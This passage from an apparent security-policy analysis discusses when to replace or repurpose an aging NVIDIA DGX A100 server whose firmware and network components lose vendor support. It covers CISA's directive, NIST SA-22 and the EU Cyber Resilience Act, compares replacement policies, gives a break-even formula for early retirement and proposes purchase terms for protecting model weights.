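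Taking protected weights off the server is the only measure here that covers every unsupported component at once. From January 2029, the DGX A100's owner could use it to test software, process public data or run models that anyone can download, which an intruder would gain nothing by copying.

When the owner gives an unsupported machine new work, they should also move it to a new network. If it stays connected to the cluster that stores model weights, an intruder can use it to attack supported servers. The owner should also erase its drives, replace any passwords and keys it has held, and remove its access to weight storage. These steps do not remove malware from the BMC or a network card.

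Some risks remain even with a public model. Users may send confidential questions or documents, and an intruder could read them or alter the answers. Fine-tuning a public model on private data also creates new weights that may need protection. Reassignment works only if the owner keeps checking what runs on the old machine, because people who are short of GPUs will be tempted to move protected models back to it.

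The table shows what each option can do for a server or switch bought from an outside vendor. Third-party maintenance can supply replacement hardware for every component except the driver, but it normally provides no new fixes for any component.

| Component | Repair with open code | Network isolation | Start-up checks | Encrypting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU driver | Kernel part only, on Turing or newer GPUs | Limits who can reach the host | Can detect altered files | No protection while the model runs, except with Confidential Computing |
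| GPU firmware | No | Limits who can reach the host | Can detect changes if the GPU reports them | No protection while the model runs |
| BMC | OpenBMC, if the machine accepts the owner's builds | Blocks outside connections but not attacks from the host | Can detect changes if a separate chip checks the BMC | Protects drives, but not memory the BMC can read |
| BIOS and microcode | BIOS on some servers; not microcode | Limits who can reach the host | Can detect changes | No protection while the model runs |
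| Network card firmware | No | Little, because the card must process traffic | Can detect changes if the card reports them | Protects data the host encrypts first |
| Ethernet switch | SONiC on compatible models, except closed chip software | Protects login interfaces only | Depends on the model | Protects weights in transit |
| InfiniBand switch | No | Protects login interfaces only | Depends on the model | Protects weights in transit |

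## When should equipment be replaced, and what do existing rules require?

The owner of the DGX A100 should plan to replace its network cards around October 2027 and take protected model weights off the server by January 2029. The owner can then use the server for less sensitive work until retiring it in January 2030. Few existing rules would require a private company to do any of this. The strictest US directive covers only devices at the edge of federal networks, and the EU's law on support periods binds manufacturers, not owners.

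### What do the rules require?

In February 2026, CISA ordered US federal civilian agencies to find and remove edge devices that have lost vendor support (Binding Operational Directive 26-02). The steps below come from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA shifts federal cyber security landscape with sweeping mandate*.

| Deadline | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Update unsupported software to a supported version, if one exists and the update wouldn't disrupt critical work |
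| May 2026 (3 months) | Report which devices on CISA's list they have |
| February 2027 (12 months) | Remove listed devices whose support has ended; extend the inventory to all edge devices that have lost support or will within a year |
| August 2027 (18 months) | Remove every unsupported edge device they have identified |
| February 2028 (24 months) | Run a continuous process that finds devices nearing the end of support and removes them before that date |

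The last step rules out any support gap, since agencies have to remove each device before its support ends.

The directive covers switches as well as routers and firewalls, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*. It applies only to edge devices, which are those at the boundary of a network, where outsiders can reach them, so it doesn't cover a switch between two GPU servers or a DGX A100. CISA added that unsupported devices "should not reside anywhere on federal networks", but it set removal deadlines only for edge devices, and it doesn't fine agencies that miss them.

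The directive also covers companies that manage network hardware or host services for an agency. It exempts services that agencies buy through FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services, so an AI developer that sells a model this way has no duties under the directive. CISA, FBI and NCSC encourage all other organisations to follow it. They count a device as unsupported once its maker stops looking for defects and issuing patches, so a contract for spare parts doesn't make it supported.

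A broader rule, SA-22, comes from NIST's catalogue of security controls, which US federal agencies apply to their own systems. It covers every component, including GPU servers and their network cards. When the maker stops supporting a component, the organisation must replace it or arrange support in-house or from an outside company. CSF Tools' *SA-22* lists it in NIST's low, moderate and high baselines, so it applies even to the least sensitive systems. FedRAMP also includes it at all three levels, according to Cloudaware's *SA-22 Unsupported System Components*. A cloud service exempt from CISA's directive must therefore still replace its unsupported servers or arrange other support for them.

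Other organisations can adopt the control as their own policy. TAMU-CC's *SA-22 Unsupported System Components*, from a public university in Texas, makes each system's owner responsible for the control. Under this policy, in-house support can mean writing patches for critical software. Owners can't do this for most of a DGX A100's firmware, because the server rejects code that NVIDIA hasn't signed. The policy also suggests isolating unsupported components to reduce the risk.

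SA-22 gives organisations more freedom than CISA's directive. An outside support contract could satisfy SA-22, but the directive requires agencies to remove edge devices that the original manufacturer no longer supports, according to HSToday's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Strengthen Edge Device Security*. SA-22 also sets no deadline for replacement. An older version of the guidance, in Tenable's *Unsupported System Components*, allowed exceptions for critical systems where newer technology wasn't available. An owner who couldn't buy new GPUs might have used that exception.

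### What does the EU's Cyber Resilience Act change?

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network, including servers, network cards and switches. Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and most of their other duties start on 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

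From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities for as long as they expect customers to use a product, and for at least five years unless the expected use is shorter. The act's introduction lists motherboards, microprocessors and switches among products that often stay in use for more than five years and should have longer support. At the time of purchase, the seller must state the month and year when support ends. A manufacturer that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

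If the owner in the example had bought a similar new server in January 2028, the seller would have had to name an end date for support no earlier than January 2033. If the server were expected to be used for six years, that date should be January 2034. If the required support period runs from the sale of each unit, Cisco's standard three years after end of sale would be too short for a customer who bought on the last day.

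The dispute over how long AI chips last could therefore affect support as well as profits. A manufacturer that convinced regulators its GPUs were useful for only three years could limit fixes to three years. NVIDIA would find that hard to argue, because it has publicly said customers use its chips for four to six years. Server makers have another argument for a shorter period, since the act lets them consider how long other companies support the core components in their products.

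The EU Cyber Resilience Act will do little for servers that are already running. It exempts products that went on the market before 11 December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them. Even then, nobody has to bring the whole product up to the new standard, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the law firm Orrick's summary of the European Commission's non-binding guidance. The act therefore doesn't change NVIDIA's obligations to fix the DGX A100.

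The reporting duty covers older products. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw must alert the authorities within 24 hours and inform affected users. The article that creates this duty doesn't limit it to the support period. If attackers began exploiting the DGX A100's BMC in mid-2029, NVIDIA might have to warn owners in the EU without having to give them a fix.

Rented hardware mostly falls outside the act. A separate EU law, the NIS2 Directive, covers the security of cloud services. A chip that a cloud company designs and runs but never sells doesn't appear to be on the market, so the five-year minimum wouldn't apply to it. This leaves out much of the hardware that the largest AI developers use.

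### The DGX A100's calendar

The table brings together the support dates for the example, assuming the server has original ConnectX-6 cards and connects to HDR switches.

| Component | Fixes probably end | Basis for the date | Time left before retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network card firmware | October 2027 | Inferred from NVIDIA's LTS lists | 27 months |
| Switch firmware | October 2027 | Inferred from NVIDIA's LTS lists | 27 months |
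| BIOS and BMC firmware | January 2029, possibly mid-2028 | NVIDIA's five-year service rule | 12 to 18 months |
| GPU driver | November 2029 or later | R620, if it is an LTS branch and supports the A100 | 2 months or none |
| Network card host software | October 2030 | NVIDIA's published plan | None |

The earliest dates are the least certain, and a written answer from NVIDIA could change them by years. The owner should ask NVIDIA by early 2027, because ordering and testing new cards can take months. If the server already has ConnectX-7 cards, the BIOS and BMC will probably lose support first.

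A lapsed BMC is more dangerous than a lapsed network card but easier to isolate, so the earlier date still matters.

### Five replacement policies

The table compares five policies for the example. It assumes that the server becomes uneconomic in January 2030, when the owner plans to retire it. The two middle columns show how long the server would hold protected weights while each part was unsupported.

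| Policy | Network card | BIOS and BMC | Cost in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run until uneconomic | 27 months | 12 months | None |
| Replace at the end of a five-year accounting life | 15 months | None | 12 months lost |
| Replace the whole server at the first lapse | None | None | 27 months lost |
| Replace only the lapsed component | None | 12 months | None |
| Move to unprotected work at the first lapse | None | None | 27 months of less valuable work |

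If the operator runs the server until it is uneconomic, electricity prices and demand for computing determine the retirement date. If this server were still worth running in January 2032, it would have run for 51 months with an unsupported network card and three years with an unsupported BMC.

Accounting life works no better as a security rule. A five-year accounting life happens to end when NVIDIA's service does, but a six-year one would keep the server until January 2030, as under the first policy. Changing the accounting life for accounting reasons could also open or close a support gap without the security team noticing.

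A rule to replace the whole server as soon as any component loses vendor support is easy to check, and it resembles what US agencies must do with edge devices. But it discards 27 of the server's 72 planned months (37.5%) because support for the network cards ends first. If ten new cards cost $2,000 each (an illustrative price), the owner could replace the old ones for $20,000 and keep the server.

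The new cards have to be a different model, because a second ConnectX-6 would run the same firmware and lose support on the same day. Orrick explains that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act exempts identical spare parts but treats a non-identical part as a separate product. A ConnectX-7 that a manufacturer puts on the EU market in 2028 would therefore come with its own stated support period. The owner should get NVIDIA's approval before exchanging the cards, because NVIDIA's DGX service covers only unmodified products.

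This policy stops working in January 2029. An owner can't buy a supported BMC for a DGX A100 separately, because a replacement mainboard would run the same firmware.

Moving the server to unprotected work avoids every gap, but doing so in October 2027 gives up 15 months of protected work that new cards would have allowed. The best plan for this server combines two of the policies. The owner installs ConnectX-7 cards by October 2027, keeps protected weights on the server until the end of 2028, and then uses it for public models or software testing until it is retired. If NVIDIA says its service ends in mid-2028, the owner should move the weights off the server by then.

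The plan depends on NVIDIA continuing to fix ConnectX-7 firmware through 2028, which is likely but not promised beyond October of that year. It also leaves the switches unsupported from October 2027. Encryption deals with much of that risk for inference but is less practical for training, so an owner who trains protected models on these servers may have to replace the switches too.

### When is early retirement worth the cost?

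An owner should retire equipment early when:

p × L > V

An owner should retire equipment when the expected loss from keeping it in use exceeds the value of the service it would still provide. The expected loss is the added probability that someone steals the weights, multiplied by the loss from a theft. If a fleet has $50 million of service left and a theft would cost $5 billion, the break-even probability is $50 million divided by $5 billion, or 1%. The owner should therefore retire the fleet if keeping it adds more than one percentage point to the probability of theft.

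Those figures are illustrative, and the threshold changes a great deal with them:

| Loss from theft | $5 million of service left | $50 million | $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 2.5% | 25% | 100% |
| $1 billion | 0.5% | 5% | 20% |
| $5 billion | 0.1% | 1% | 4% |
| $20 billion | 0.025% | 0.25% | 1% |

The first row is close to the highest training cost that RAND cited in 2024. But training cost is a poor measure of the owner's loss, because a thief takes a copy and leaves the original. The loss depends on what the thief or a competitor does with the copy, and it could be much smaller or larger than the training cost.

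The added probability is harder to estimate. Suppose usable flaws appear at a rate of 0.4 a year, one of the rates used earlier, which gives a 33% chance of at least one during a one-year gap. Suppose also a 10% chance that a capable intruder gets inside the network that year and tries to use such a flaw, and that half of those intruders would have failed without it. Multiplying the three gives 1.6%, which is above the 1% threshold, so the owner should retire the fleet. If isolation makes two-thirds of the flaws unreachable, the result falls to 0.6%, and the owner should keep it.

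Nobody has measured the 10% or the half, and reasonable estimates of either could differ by a factor of five. The rule can't produce a precise retirement date, but it can show which disagreements would affect the decision. Nearly any plausible estimate favours retirement for an owner with $5 million of service left and $20 billion at stake, but few do when $200 million of service is left and $1 billion is at stake.

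Moving a fleet often loses less than the full value of its service, because the equipment can still earn money from unprotected work. If the $50 million fleet could earn $35 million this way, moving it costs only $15 million, and the threshold falls from 1% to 0.3%. The 0.6% in the example above exceeds that threshold, so the owner should move the fleet even with isolation. This remaining income is the main reason to prefer moving old equipment over scrapping it.

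An owner also has to apply the rule to similar machines as a group. Suppose 1,000 identical servers have the same unpatched flaw and can all load the same model. Retiring one barely changes the probability of theft, because an intruder can attack any of the other 999. Every server would seem worth keeping if the owner judged them one at a time, so the owner should compare the cost of moving all 1,000 with the risk they create together.

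An owner could also wait for a serious flaw to appear before moving the weights. If the $50 million is spread evenly over 12 months, each month of service is worth about $4.2 million, and the monthly threshold is about one in 1,200. The risk might stay below that until someone publishes a usable flaw, then rise far above it. An owner with spare supported servers could keep using the old fleet and move the weights within hours of a warning. But attackers often exploit a flaw before anyone announces it.

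The rule's threshold depends on whose losses are counted. If a theft costs the developer $1 billion and other people $4 billion, perhaps because criminals use the stolen model, the threshold is 5% for the developer and 1% for society. Between 1% and 5%, a developer that considers only its own losses will keep hardware it ought to retire. This is the best argument for a rule that binds owners. The Cyber Resilience Act is not such a rule, because it lets owners run unsupported equipment indefinitely.

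### What should a buyer ask for?

Owners can prevent most support gaps before buying the hardware. The European Union lets buyers demand stricter security terms than the Cyber Resilience Act requires. Three terms would have addressed most of the DGX A100's problems.

The first clause commits the vendor to provide security fixes for the planned service life. For this server, it might have required NVIDIA to fix newly found vulnerabilities in the BIOS, BMC, GPU and network card firmware until 31 January 2030. The clause should give a calendar date, because an interval counted from end of sale depends on a decision the vendor hasn't made yet. It should also name exact models and cover code from other suppliers, which NVIDIA's standard DGX terms exclude. Adding six to twelve months would allow for late delivery of the replacement machines.

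A date alone doesn't prevent slow fixes, so the buyer also needs a limit on how long fixes can take. Under the act, manufacturers should release security updates "without delay", which is hard to enforce without a specific deadline. A contract could allow 90 days from public disclosure for severe flaws and 30 days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. NVIDIA's record suggests it would resist such terms or charge for them, since only three of the twelve DGX A100 flaws examined earlier had a fix within six months. The contract also needs a penalty for missing the deadlines, such as a refund large enough to pay for moving the work to other machines.

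The buyer should also ask for a list of the software inside the firmware. An owner who knew that the BMC contained an old version of Expat could have asked for the fix in 2024 instead of waiting for NVIDIA to include it in 2026.

The third term lets the owner make repairs after the vendor stops making them. The act suggests that manufacturers consider releasing source code at that point, either to the public or to a company that will continue the fixes, but doesn't require it. A contract could oblige the vendor to deposit the code with a third party, which would release it when support ended or the vendor went out of business.

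The clause should also require a final update that makes the server accept firmware signed with the owner's key. A vendor has good reason to keep its own signing key secret, because anyone who obtained it could sign malicious firmware for every other customer's machines.

Few buyers can get all of this. A company ordering 50,000 GPUs can negotiate, but the buyer of one DGX usually has to accept standard terms. Small buyers can still ask for a written end-of-support date and choose another product if the answer is vague. Companies that rent can ask their cloud provider for the right to move to supported machines before support for their current ones ends.

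### Objections to early replacement

The most common objection to replacing equipment is cost, and it is often right about whole servers. Scrapping a working server because of its network cards probably wastes money that would do more good elsewhere, such as on stronger access controls. The objection is weaker against replacing only the cards or moving model weights, because these cost a small fraction as much as a new server.

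Chip scarcity raises the value of old GPUs, which raises the break-even threshold and can justify keeping them longer. But an owner can move protected weights off unsupported servers without buying new ones. If 5% of a developer's GPUs are in unsupported servers, it only needs to find work without protected weights for that 5%, such as software tests or experiments with public models. This is harder for a company that only serves its own private models, or whose old servers are all in one datacentre. Such a company may have to accept some risk for a few months while it waits for new machines, and should isolate the old ones until then.

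Early replacement can also waste hardware that took a lot of energy and material to make. Resale helps if the next owner runs public models, though NVIDIA's service contract doesn't transfer with the machine. For products sold from December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to keep each security update available for at least ten years, so a second owner can still install the old fixes. Longer support would reduce waste more than resale does, because the first owner would have no security reason to replace the server. Reducing waste is therefore another reason to seek the purchase terms above.

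The objection that new servers have immature firmware is harder to answer. Few people have tested their code, and some servers ship with known flaws, such as those in the management controller on NVIDIA's newer GPU boards. Moving weights from an old server to a new one could therefore increase the risk at first. No public data compares the number of exploitable flaws in new and old AI servers, so the size of this effect is unknown.

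However, owners can expect fixes for flaws that researchers find in a new server, but not in an unsupported one. An owner can avoid the worst of a new server's early period by using it for work that doesn't need protection for the first few months, then moving the model weights onto it after its first firmware updates. This requires buying the replacement before the old server loses support.

Buying a model about a year after its launch avoids much of the trouble with early firmware and expiring support. A customer who bought a DGX A100 in May 2021 would have had several rounds of early firmware fixes available. If the customer retired the server after six years, in May 2027, that would be five months before the first component in the calendar is likely to lose support.
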